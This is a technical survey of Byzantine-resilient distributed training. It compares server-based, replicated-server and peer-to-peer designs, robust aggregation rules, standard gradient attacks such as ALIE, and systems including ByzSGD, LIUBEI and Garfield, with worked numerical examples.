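# Byzantine-resilient training without a parameter server: gossip and all-reduce compared with server designs

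## Three ways to combine gradients, and what robust aggregation guarantees with a trusted server

Byzantine-resilient training studies how many machines can train one model together when some of them send false updates, whether through a hardware fault, a software bug or malice. In most methods, every machine sends its update to a trusted central computer, the parameter server, which combines the updates with a rule that a few bad inputs cannot move far. In other methods, there is no server and the machines average among themselves. For methods with a server, researchers have proved upper and lower bounds on the damage bad machines can do. These bounds match up to constants, which makes them the natural benchmark for training without a server.

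### One training step in three architectures

A model is a long vector of parameters x, and training lowers a loss function f(x) that measures the model's errors on data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly estimates the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, from a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction: x ← x − ηg, where η is the step size. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes data parallelism from schemes that split the model itself. In data parallelism, every machine keeps a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. Each machine therefore computes a different gradient, and the system has to combine them.

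In a simple example, five nodes train a model with one parameter, currently 5.0. The nodes compute gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, whose mean is 1.0. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter should move to 4.9.

With a parameter server, the round follows the steps described in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018). The nodes pull the current parameter value, 5.0, from the server, compute their gradients and send them back. The server waits for all five gradients, averages them, updates the parameter to 4.9 and broadcasts it. Each node sends one full gradient and receives one full model, but it doesn't receive the other nodes' gradients.

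All-reduce gets the same answer without the server. Each peer already holds the value 5.0. The peers exchange gradients until all of them hold the mean, 1.0, and each then updates its own copy to 4.9. Real gradients have millions of coordinates or more, so the peers cut the vector into n blocks. Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Dive into Big Model Training*, divide the exchange into a reduce-scatter, after which each peer holds the finished sum of one block, and an all-gather, in which each peer passes its finished block to the rest. For a gradient of M bytes, a peer sends (n−1)M/n bytes in each half. With five peers, each sends 1.6M bytes in total, while a single server would receive 5M and send 5M. Liu and Jiang give this congestion at the server as the reason all-reduce is faster in most training jobs. In butterfly all-reduce, peer 1 receives only the first fifth of each peer's gradient. In ring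 all-reduce, the blocks travel as running sums, so a peer mostly receives sums that already combine several other peers' gradients.

Gossip averaging drops the requirement that all nodes end up with the same model. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, write the step in two parts. Node i first makes a local step, x_i − ηg_i, and then replaces the result with a weighted average Σ_j W_ij x_j over itself and its neighbours, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose the five nodes sit in a circle and each gives weight one third to itself and to the node on either side. After the local step they hold 4.90, 4.89, 4.91, 4.90 and 4.90. After averaging, node 1 holds about 4.897, node 4 about 4.903, and the other three 4.900. The average over all nodes is still 4.9, but no node has computed it. Further rounds shrink the remaining differences at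 a speed that depends on the shape of the network. Each node sends its full model to its two neighbours and receives theirs, but it does not receive the other two nodes' models directly.

### What a Byzantine node may do

Engineers classify faults by how badly the faulty component behaves. Bouhata and colleagues list crashes, failures to answer some inputs, and answers that come too early or too late. Their most general category is the Byzantine fault, in which the component can do anything. The name comes from a problem Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982 about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

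In the machine-learning version, f of the n nodes are Byzantine and may send any vector they like. Papers usually assume a strong attacker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) both let the Byzantine nodes collude and give them full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest nodes have sent. A Byzantine node gains nothing special by staying silent in the model of Blanchard and colleagues, because rounds are synchronous and the server counts a missing vector as zero. In work on training without a server, He and colleagues assume that Byzantine nodes cannot change an honest node's memory or tamper with messages between honest nodes. Most convergence proofs also need the set of Byzantine nodes to stay the same from round to round.

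In a server design, the damage depends on the fraction δ = f/n, because each node sends one vector to one recipient. In a peer-to-peer design, a Byzantine node can send a different message over each connection. For this reason, He and colleagues count the weight that Byzantine neighbours hold at each honest node, and call the overall fraction irrelevant. If node 5 in the circle of five is Byzantine, it makes up one fifth of the nodes but holds a third of the weight at nodes 1 and 4 and none at nodes 2 and 3. It can also pull node 1 up while pulling node 4 down.

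### Rules that replace the mean

Suppose node 5 now sends −100 to the server instead of its honest 1.0. The five inputs are (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, −100), and their mean is −19.2. The server would move the parameter from 5.0 to 6.92, in the wrong direction and about twenty times too far. Node 5 could produce any other mean too. For example, it could send 31 to make the mean 7. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, for any weighted sum in which every node has a non-zero weight, one Byzantine node that knows the other vectors can make the sum equal any vector it chooses.

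A robust aggregation rule therefore has to be non-linear. The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value of each coordinate, which here is 1.0. The **trimmed mean** discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Here it discards 1.1 and −100, which leaves an average of 0.97. If the share trimmed at each end is at least the Byzantine fraction, any false value that remains lies between honest ones. Yin and colleagues analysed both rules for distributed gradient descent.

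**Krum**, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, outputs one of the submitted vectors unchanged. It scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and chooses the vector with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each value is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and −100 scores more than 20,000, so Krum outputs 1.0. If the score included distances to all vectors, two colluding nodes could defeat the rule. One would send an enormous vector that shifts the centre of the set, and the other would send a vector at that new centre, which would get the lowest score. Xie and colleagues found that Krum is vulnerable when an attacker can corrupt different nodes in different coordinates. Every submitted vector may then contain a false entry, in which case Krum's output contains one too.

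**Centred clipping**, introduced by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, uses every vector but limits how far each can move the result. It starts from a reference point v, by default the previous round's aggregate. It shortens each difference x_i − v to length τ if it is longer, then adds the average of the resulting differences to v. With v = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the four honest nodes contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the attacker's −100.8 shrinks to −0.5, and the result is 0.86. If the step is repeated, the result converges to 0.875. This is short of the honest mean of 1.0, but the attacker can contribute at most τ/n per step, whatever it sends. Someone must choose τ, and a good value depends on how widely the honest vectors scatter.

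**Worker momentum** can be combined with any of these rules. Each honest node keeps a running average of its own gradients, m_i ← (1 − β)g_i + βm_i, and sends m_i instead of its latest gradient. With β = 0.9, it averages over roughly the last ten gradients, which reduces the random noise in the honest messages and makes false messages easier to distinguish from them.

### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

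A value of −100 among values near 1 is easy to reject. The attacks that researchers use as standard tests are mostly subtler.

**Sign flipping** and **label flipping** can both happen by accident. In sign flipping, a Byzantine node computes its gradient correctly but sends the negative. In label flipping, it follows the protocol exactly but uses data with the wrong labels. In the experiments in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), for example, a handwritten digit y has the label 9 − y.

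*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the attack known as **ALIE**. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values in each coordinate. If the data is identically distributed across nodes, it can do this using only its own nodes' gradients. All Byzantine nodes then send the mean shifted by z standard deviations, with z as large as possible while a few honest nodes probably still lie further out. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 nodes are Byzantine, so they need 2 honest nodes beyond them to form a majority of 26. Under a normal distribution that allows z = 1.75, and the median then lands on the false value. The paper reports that corrupting 20% of the nodes was enough to cut the accuracy of an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset by 50%, and that defences such as Krum and the trimmed mean could not stop the attack.

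**Inner product manipulation** tries to turn the step in the wrong direction. Gradient descent lowers the loss only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point in roughly the same direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) observes that this inner product can be negative even when the aggregate is within a bounded distance of the true gradient. The Byzantine nodes send the honest mean times a small negative number −ε. Suppose four honest nodes report −0.3, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.1, with mean 0.5, and three Byzantine nodes each send −0.1. The median of the seven values is −0.1, which is closer to the honest mean than the honest value −0.3 is, but it has the wrong sign, so the step raises the loss. The plain mean of the seven values, 0.24, keeps the correct sign under this particular attack.

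The original guarantee for Krum leaves room for such attacks. Blanchard and colleagues proved a positive inner product when 2f + 2 < n, but only while the gradient is long compared with its noise. With 25 nodes, 5 of them Byzantine, the condition requires a gradient about 11 times as long as the typical noise in one node's estimate. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so the condition fails there.

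ALIE and inner product manipulation do little harm in any one round, but the damage accumulates because they always push in the same direction. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in *Learning from History* that no aggregation rule can fully prevent this if it ignores which node sent which vector in earlier rounds. An error of order δσ² remains even on simple convex problems, where σ² is the variance of a single node's gradient noise. This result covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum when nodes send plain gradients. Worker momentum avoids the limit because averaging over time reduces honest nodes' noise but not a consistent false push. The same paper tests this on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes, 5 of them Byzantine (11 for inner product manipulation). Momentum generally improved every rule. Clipping did best in almost all runs, and under ALIE and inner product manipulation it finished close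 to training without attackers. The paper also introduced the clipping rule, so the comparison is not independent.

### The guarantee with a trusted server

To state what a robust rule achieves, let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if its output x̂ stays close to the honest mean x̄ in the sense that

E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ²

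for every Byzantine fraction δ up to a breakdown point δ_max, with a constant c. The definition asks for exact recovery of the honest mean when nobody is Byzantine, and also when all honest vectors coincide. No rule can improve on the order δρ². Beyond one half the error can be infinite, because a Byzantine majority can imitate an honest population located anywhere it likes.

The theoretical limit on the Byzantine fraction δ is one half, but some rules are proven only for smaller fractions. Centred clipping has a proof for δ up to 0.1, with an unoptimised constant of 4,000. Several other rules have a guarantee only when combined with bucketing, a step from the paper of that name. The server sorts the vectors into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages. These averages resemble each other more than the raw vectors do, but one Byzantine vector corrupts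 the average of its whole group. With bucketing, Krum tolerates δ below one quarter, and the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs) tolerate δ below one half. For the coordinate-wise median, the error bound also grows with the number of parameters.

A bound on one aggregation has to become a bound on a whole training run. The analysis in the bucketing paper combines any robust rule with worker momentum. It assumes that the loss is smooth (its gradient changes at a bounded rate L), that honest gradients are unbiased with noise variance at most σ², and that the honest nodes' true gradients differ from their common mean by at most ζ² in average squared distance. This ζ² is the heterogeneity of the data. After T rounds the average squared length of the gradient, which would be zero at a perfect stopping point, is at most of order

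cδζ² + σ·√((L·F₀/T)·(cδ + 1/n)) + L·F₀/T,

where F₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The last two terms vanish as T grows. In the middle one, the 1/n is the usual benefit of sharing work among n nodes, and the cδ beside it is a part of the noise that no number of extra nodes removes. The term cδζ² does not vanish at all. Training converges to a neighbourhood of a solution whose size, in squared gradient length, is of order δζ², and it stays there.

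Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, however long it runs, because an honest node with unusual data looks the same as an attacker. Suppose ten nodes report on one parameter; eight send 0 and two send 2.5. If the two are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. If all ten are honest and the two hold rare data, it is 0.5. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its output must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. In general, a fraction δ of honest nodes can differ from the others by about ζ/√δ without exceeding the heterogeneity ζ². Including or excluding them shifts the mean by about √δ·ζ, whose square is δζ². In the example, δ = 0.2 and ζ² = 1. Momentum does not help, because the two nodes differ in the same way every round.

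When all nodes draw from the same distribution, more data per node reduces the attacker's influence as well as the sampling error. Yin and colleagues showed for strongly convex losses that, with N examples on each of n nodes, the best achievable error in the parameters is of order δ/√N + 1/√(nN), up to logarithmic factors, and that the trimmed mean achieves it. When nodes hold different data, ζ² depends on how the data is split, and larger samples from the same sources do not reduce it.

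Heterogeneity also hurts in practice, sometimes even without an attacker. The bucketing paper tested the rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with different digits on different nodes. One test had no Byzantine nodes, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, the digits were balanced and 5 of 25 nodes ran a "mimic" attack, in which all Byzantine nodes copy the messages of one honest node. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, and they give that node's data several times its proper weight.

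| Test accuracy (%), different data on each node | Rare digits, no attack | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.75 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Krum and the medians work poorly on such data because they rely on a typical node, and no node is typical. The plain mean withstands this attack better than any of the robust rules, although a single large false vector would make it useless. Clipping does nearly as well as the plain mean because it doesn't discard any node's vector.

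One known way to avoid the lower bound is to use a model large enough to fit every honest node's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero near the solution, and so do their differences. Under an assumption of this kind, and with δ small enough relative to the remaining disagreement, Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence to an exact stationary point. They consider the assumption realistic for modern over-parameterised networks, but it has to hold for the honest nodes' data jointly, which is hard to check when nobody may look at the data.

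### What the server contributes

These results require the server to do more than add vectors. Krum needs the distance between every pair of vectors, and clipping needs the full length of each difference. The server can compute both because it holds all n complete vectors. A peer in butterfly all-reduce holds only one block of each vector, and a vector can look normal in that block but have extreme values in others. A gossip node has complete vectors, but only from its neighbours.

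The server also sends every node the same result. A Byzantine node can therefore do harm only through the one message it sends each round, and the convergence proof can follow a single model. Under gossip, each honest node has its own model, and an attacker can exploit the differences between them. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, point out that a server removes all disagreement in one step, whereas gossip may need many consecutive steps, during which bias from Byzantine neighbours accumulates.

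Finally, these guarantees assume that the server is honest. Blanchard and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and add that replicating the server with standard techniques could remove this single point of failure. Gaucher and colleagues, reviewing server-based work up to 2025, note that all of it still relies on a trusted server. In butterfly all-reduce, each of the n peers acts as the server for its own block, so a Byzantine peer is also a Byzantine server for 1/n of the model.

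## Replicated parameter servers: ByzSGD and the Garfield comparison

The smallest departure from a single trusted server is to run several servers and assume only that most are honest. In state machine replication, the standard technique, the servers run a consensus protocol before every update so that all honest servers apply the same updates in the same order and hold identical models. Consensus takes several rounds of messages, and in training each message would carry a gradient or a model of up to hundreds of megabytes. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) proposed ByzSGD, which needs less communication because it lets the honest servers' models differ slightly and pulls them back together from time to time.

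### A training step with several servers

In ByzSGD, every server keeps its own copy of the model, and all honest copies start equal. At each step, every server sends its model to every worker. A worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the models that arrive first, computes a gradient at that median, and sends the gradient to every server. As long as most of the models the worker uses are honest, each coordinate of the median lies within the range of the honest models, so a Byzantine server can shift the median only by as much as the honest models differ.

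Each server then combines the gradients that arrive first, using minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), and updates its own copy. Given q gradients, of which f may be Byzantine, MDA considers every possible group of q − f gradients and averages the group whose two most distant members are closest together. It tolerates far more noise than Krum. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, MDA's condition requires a gradient just over half as long as the typical noise in one worker's estimate, while Krum's requires one about 11 times as long as that noise. MDA's drawback is computing time, since with 8 Byzantine workers out of 20 there are 125,970 groups to compare.

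### Why honest servers drift apart, and what brings them back

Two honest servers that start from the same model can apply different updates, because each uses the gradients that reach it first. A Byzantine worker can also send different gradients to each server. MDA keeps the combined gradients of two honest servers within three times the largest distance between honest gradients, but these differences add up over many steps. As the models separate, workers also compute gradients at points further apart, which makes the honest gradients differ more.

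Every T steps, the servers send their models to each other, and each takes the coordinate-wise median of the first few it has, including its own. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive a limit on T. If honest models are never more than K apart and the loss is L-smooth, honest gradients differ by at most LK, so one step of size η widens the gap between two servers' models by at most 3ηLK. After T steps the gap is at most 3ηLKT, which stays below K if T ≤ 1/(3ηL). The derivation ignores the random noise in the gradients, which also drives the models apart. In the experiments, T is 333.

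A one-parameter example shows how the median reduces the gap between honest servers. One of five servers is Byzantine, and the honest ones hold 4.88, 4.90, 4.91 and 4.93. The Byzantine server may never answer, so each honest server waits for only four models, including its own. The server at 4.88 receives 4.90, 4.91 and a false −100. The median of four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two, here 4.89. The server at 4.93 receives 4.91, 4.90 and a false +100, and moves to 4.92. Whatever the Byzantine server sends, all four honest servers end up between 4.89 and 4.92, so the spread falls from 0.05 to at most 0.03. If each server waited for only three models, the one at 4.88 might receive 4.90 and −100 and stay at 4.88. This is why ByzSGD requires at least 2f + 2 models for the median, one more than an honest majority needs.

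The method can stall. If two honest servers hold 4.88 and two hold 4.93, each may receive values from the other server in its pair, one server in the other pair and the Byzantine server. The medians then leave all four values unchanged. El-Mhamdi and colleagues handle such cases by assuming that every possible pattern of arriving messages has probability at least ρ. The median never increases the spread in any coordinate, and under this assumption each exchange shrinks it on average by a factor of at least 1 − ρ/4. An attacker who could delay honest messages could keep the two pairs apart indefinitely. In the paper's threat model, however, Byzantine nodes can read all traffic and send anything or nothing, but they cannot delay other nodes' messages.

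The proven rate is also extremely slow. With nine servers, one of them Byzantine, there are about 10¹⁴ possible patterns, so ρ can be at most about 10⁻¹⁴. The small example suggests that servers agree much faster in practice, but the proof establishes only that they agree eventually.

### Limits and assumptions

ByzSGD does not assume any bound on message delays. A server that has received gradients from n − f workers cannot distinguish whether the other f are slow or deliberately silent, so it has to proceed without them. Up to f of the gradients it has received may be false, and the honest ones outnumber them only if n − f > 2f, so ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 1 workers. It needs at least 3f + 2 servers because the median includes an extra model. These requirements are the basis for ByzSGD's main claim that it tolerates up to a third of the workers and a third of the servers being Byzantine.

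The proof as written covers fewer server configurations than this, because it also assumes that each median uses at most (n − f)/2 models. Each median needs at least 2f + 2 models, so n must be at least 5f + 4. With one Byzantine server, that means nine servers instead of five.

The main theorem states that the gradient tends to zero at every honest server, assuming identically distributed data, a smooth loss and a step size that shrinks to zero. It also assumes that the gradient stays above a fixed positive threshold, which grows with the noise, the number of parameters and 1/ρ. A gradient that tends to zero must eventually fall below this threshold, so the argument can at most establish progress until it does, and a tiny ρ makes the threshold very high. El-Mhamdi and colleagues attribute a loss of accuracy in their experiments to MDA, which brings training only to within some distance of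 a minimum. They leave open the cases of data that is not identically distributed and of training without servers.

The ByzSGD tests used CifarNet, an image classifier with 1.8 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with up to 20 workers and 6 servers. Without an attack, final accuracy was around 5% lower than with ordinary TensorFlow, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer to reach 60% accuracy. The ALIE attack had a clear effect once more than a fifth of the workers were Byzantine. With 8 Byzantine workers out of 20, accuracy fell to around 40%, compared with 67% without the attack. Larger batches, which reduce gradient noise, made training more robust.

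There is less evidence on Byzantine servers. In the attack experiments, a single Byzantine server sent reversed models, random weights, models with a tenth of the weights set to zero, or models with every weight multiplied by 1.035. Training reached high accuracy under all four attacks. The runs configured to tolerate two or three Byzantine servers included no attackers.

### LIUBEI: checking one model instead of reading them all

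ByzSGD adds no rounds of communication to a normal step, but it multiplies the number of messages. With 20 workers and 6 servers, each step moves 120 models and 120 gradients, compared with 20 of each for a single server. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) introduced LIUBEI, which removes most of the model traffic by having each worker fetch one model from one server and test whether it is plausible. El Mhamdi and colleagues later merged this work into the ByzSGD paper, where it became the synchronous version of ByzSGD.

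LIUBEI needs a synchronous network, in which every message arrives within a known time. An honest server will then have received the worker's last gradient, so the worker can predict roughly what the next model should look like. It takes its last model θ and gradient g and computes its own guess, θ − ηg. It then fetches a model from the server whose turn it is, computes a new gradient g′ there, and applies two tests:

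- The *Lipschitz filter* computes the ratio ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖ηg‖, which compares the change in the gradient with the length of the worker's own predicted step. The worker accepts the model only if this ratio is not unusually high compared with earlier ones. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, the cut-off is the 75th percentile.
- The *models filter* rejects a model that lies too far from the worker's guess.

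If a model fails either test, the worker tries the next server, and it needs at most f + 1 attempts. The worker computes a gradient for each model it rejects. All servers still receive every gradient. Every T steps, the servers exchange models and the workers read models from all servers.

Each filter is meant to catch bad models that the other misses, since a model very far away can still produce an ordinary-looking gradient, and a model close by can lie in a direction that raises the loss. But the distance limit is loose, because it has to allow for the worst possible drift between honest servers since their last exchange. At T = 333, with 20 workers of which 8 may be Byzantine, the limit is between about 375 and 1,040 times the length of one gradient step. A Byzantine server can therefore send a model that is many gradient steps away and still stay within the limit, and none of the four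 server attacks in the experiments was designed to exploit this.

Reducing traffic this way also requires more servers. On a synchronous network, having each worker read every model and take the median requires n > 2f, while the Lipschitz filter requires n > 3f. In return, LIUBEI processed 70% more updates per second than GuanYu, an earlier asynchronous algorithm from the same group. LIUBEI took about 24% longer to converge than ordinary TensorFlow and lost about 5% in accuracy. In tests of the merged version without an attack, the filters rejected fewer than 1% of honest models.

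### Three architectures on one software library

Speed comparisons between separate papers mix the effects of architecture and code quality. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) avoided much of this problem by building three architectures from the same components. The first has a trusted server with a robust aggregation rule. The second has replicated servers that exchange models at every step. The third is peer-to-peer, so each node robustly combines gradients from all the others, updates its model, then collects the others' models and combines those too. Garfield's trusted-server version ran faster than the earlier system AggregaThor (Damaskinos, El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019), so the trusted server is a fair baseline.

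The tests ran on Grid5000, a French research cluster, with six image classifiers ranging from 80,000 parameters to 129 million (VGG). The CPU tests used TensorFlow with 18 workers and 6 servers, of which 3 workers and 1 server could be Byzantine. The GPU tests used PyTorch with 10 workers and 3 servers, and again 3 workers and 1 server could be Byzantine. The peer-to-peer runs used only the workers. Guerraoui and colleagues also built a crash-tolerant version, which keeps spare servers in case one stops but uses ordinary gradient averaging.

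| Time per update, as a multiple of the ordinary framework's | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, robust rule | 1.7–5.9 | 1.05–3.2 |
| Spare servers, crashes only | 1.8–6.4 | 1.07–3.9 |
| Replicated servers, robust rule | 1.9–6.4 | 1.1–3.9 |
| Peer-to-peer, robust rule | 2.6–12.4 | 1.2–5.3 |

Each range covers the different models. The paper's text evidently mislabels the peer-to-peer range as a second set of trusted-server figures, judging by the range's size and place in the list. The two columns differ in framework, number of nodes and aggregation rule, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

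Replicating servers to tolerate Byzantine faults adds little overhead beyond replicating them to tolerate crashes, since both send gradients to several machines. Guerraoui and colleagues report that tolerating Byzantine servers adds 53% overhead compared with using a trusted server. In a separate CPU test, tolerating one Byzantine server added 33%. Tolerating more Byzantine workers, with the total number of workers fixed, barely affected speed.

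For ResNet-50, a classifier with 24 million parameters, communication accounted for at least 75% of the overhead on the CPU cluster, and robust aggregation for less than 11%. Computing the gradients took about 1.6 seconds per step in every architecture. Replicating the servers required 42% more communication than using a trusted one. Peer-to-peer nodes spent twice as long on aggregation as the trusted server because they aggregate models as well as gradients, but this still took much less time than sending them.

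The peer-to-peer version was also the only one whose throughput did not increase as nodes were added. Its communication time grew with the square of the number of nodes, while the ordinary framework's grew linearly. With 18 nodes, each exchange takes 18 × 17 = 306 messages, and each step has two exchanges.

All of Garfield's versions reached almost the same accuracy on CifarNet, but on ResNet-50 the Byzantine-tolerant versions lost up to 10%. The loss was largest for peer-to-peer training without a bound on delays. The crash-tolerant version lost nothing, which suggests that the robust rules, and in some cases the drift between servers, caused the loss.

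These speed tests contained no attackers. Guerraoui and colleagues attacked only the replicated-server version and the two versions that have no robust rule. One worker and one server sent either random vectors or their true vectors multiplied by −100, and only the replicated-server version learned. The experiments therefore compare the speed of the three architectures, but not their resistance to attack.

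The absolute slowdowns are dated. The CPU machines had two ten-core Intel Xeon E5-2630 v4 processors and two 10-gigabit network links, and the largest model is tiny by 2026 standards. Communication's share of each step grows with faster processors and shrinks with faster networks. Some of the overhead also came from the software. Garfield replaces TensorFlow's built-in system for sharing work between machines because a Byzantine node could use it to run code on honest ones, and converting data for the replacement takes noticeable time.

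The message counts do not depend on the hardware, but they apply only to peers that send complete vectors to all other peers. With 18 nodes and a model of M bytes, each peer in Garfield's version sends up to 34M bytes per step. In ordinary all-reduce, which has no Byzantine protection, each peer would send about 1.9M bytes.

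## Every peer talks to every peer: averaging agreement and nearest-neighbour averaging

Suppose four peers train a one-parameter model without a server, and each sends its model to all the others. The honest peers hold 0, 1 and 2. The Byzantine peer sends −10 to the peer at 0, 1 to the peer at 1, and +10 to the peer at 2. Each honest peer then applies the trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest of its four values and averages the other two. The peer at 0 drops −10 and 2 and gets 0.5. The peer at 1 drops 0 and 2 and gets 1. The peer at 2 drops 0 and +10 and gets 1.5. All three results lie within the honest range, so the rule has worked at every peer, but the honest peers still hold different models. A trusted server would have received one value from the Byzantine node and returned one result to everybody.

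If the attacker repeats the attack, the distance between the outer peers halves each round, from 2 to 1 to 0.5, but never reaches zero. The attacker can also shift the average. If it sends −10 to all three peers, they immediately agree on 0.5, although the honest mean is 1. A peer-to-peer algorithm therefore has to limit both the disagreement between honest peers and the shift in their mean. Disagreement matters because a gradient computed at one model may be useless for a distant one, and averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one.

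### How much agreement training needs

The strictest remedy is consensus, in which all honest peers end up with exactly the same vector. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if even one node may fail, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network, where messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. Consensus is possible under stronger timing assumptions, but it requires the heavy traffic that ByzSGD was designed to avoid.

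Approximate agreement, a weaker goal from the 1980s, lets honest peers end up slightly apart, but their outputs must stay in the convex hull of the honest inputs, the smallest convex region containing them. For a single number, this means staying between the lowest and highest honest values. The requirement is much harder to meet with more parameters. A peer cannot tell which input is false, so its output has to lie in the hull of the remaining inputs whichever one it leaves out. With two parameters and three inputs at the corners of a triangle, leaving out one corner leaves the opposite side, and the three sides have no point in common. The peer therefore needs a fourth input, and since it cannot wait for a Byzantine peer that may stay silent, there must be five peers in total. Every further parameter adds another corner and requires another peer.

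An algorithm that Mendes and Herlihy published in 2013 needs n > f(d + 2) peers to tolerate f Byzantine ones when the model has d parameters, and its computing time grows like n^d. To tolerate one Byzantine peer while training ResNet-50, it would need about 24 million peers.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, showed that training needs less than this. They define a problem called averaging agreement, which drops the convex hull and asks only that the outputs stay near the honest mean. Let Δ(x) be the diameter of the honest inputs, meaning the largest distance between any two of them, and let x̄ be their mean. For any whole number N that the user chooses, the honest outputs y must satisfy

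Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x)/2^N and ‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C·Δ(x).

For randomised algorithms, the same bounds apply to the expected squares. The averaging constant C limits the total shift over all rounds, however large N is. In the example with four peers, one round halves the diameter, and sending −10 to everybody shifts the mean by a quarter of the diameter.

### Why averaging and learning are the same problem

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that an algorithm for averaging agreement can be turned into a training algorithm, and vice versa, with essentially no loss in the guarantee. Let K be the largest difference between two honest peers' true gradients at the same model. With averaging constant C, honest peers can train until their models are within any chosen distance δ of each other and the gradient at their average model has length at most (1 + δ)CK. Both bounds are again on expected squares.

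The reverse direction follows from giving each peer j the loss ½‖θ − x_j‖², where x_j is its input vector. The gradient of this loss is θ − x_j, so the distance between two peers' gradients equals the distance between their inputs, and K equals Δ(x). The average loss is lowest at the mean of the inputs, and the norm of its gradient at any point is that point's distance from the mean. A training algorithm that works on these losses therefore computes an approximate average, so any limit on averaging agreement is also a limit on training.

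K is a maximum over pairs of peers, while the heterogeneity ζ² in the server results is an average. The two can be compared in the case used to prove the server's lower bound, where a fraction δ of the honest nodes differ from the rest by ζ/√δ. There K = ζ/√δ, so the unavoidable squared error of order δζ² is of order δ²K². A peer-to-peer method whose constant C is proportional to the Byzantine fraction therefore matches the best order a server can achieve in this case.

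The training algorithm, LEARN, starts all peers from the same model, which they generate from a shared random seed. Iteration t then has four steps:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of its own data.
2. The peers run averaging agreement on the gradients with N = ⌈log₂ t⌉, which shrinks the differences at least t-fold.
3. Each peer takes a step using its own version of the agreed gradient.
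4. The peers run averaging agreement on the resulting models with N = 1, which halves the differences.

Step 4 keeps removing old disagreement, and step 2 adds less new disagreement at each iteration, so the squared diameter of the honest models falls like 1/t². At the end, the peers use the shared seed to pick one iteration at random, and each returns its model from that iteration.

LEARN reduces gradient noise by enlarging the batches as training proceeds, and does not use momentum. When all peers draw from the same data distribution, a simpler version skips step 2 and can make the gradient as small as the user likes.

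### Two algorithms for averaging agreement

Both algorithms work in an asynchronous network where the attacker can delay any honest message for any finite time, which ByzSGD's threat model does not allow. Every round has to bring the honest peers closer together, however long the delays are. Peers can verify who sent a message, so the attacker cannot impersonate honest peers or invent new ones.

One algorithm repeats minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), the rule that ByzSGD's servers apply to gradients. In each round, a peer waits for n − f vectors, finds the n − 2f that lie closest together, and averages them. Any two honest peers choose groups that share at least one honest vector. A Byzantine vector in either group is no farther from this shared vector than the honest diameter, which is the largest distance between two honest vectors. The distance between the two peers' averages is therefore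 at most 4f/(n − 2f) times the previous honest diameter. This factor is below 1 only if n is at least 6f + 1. With one Byzantine peer, it is 4/5 when n = 7 and 1/2 when n = 10.

The condition on n reflects a real limit of the method, not only of the proof. In an example with six peers, the five honest ones hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker sends −1.99 to each peer at −1 and delays one of the messages containing 1. Each peer at −1 then sees −1.99, −1, −1, 0 and 1, and must keep the four values with the smallest spread. Dropping the honest 1 leaves a spread of 1.99, while dropping the false value leaves a spread of 2, so the peer keeps the false value and moves only to −0.9975. Similarly, the attacker sends 1.99 to each peer at 1 and delays one of the messages containing −1. By choosing values even closer to −2 and 2, it can make the progress in each round as small as it likes.

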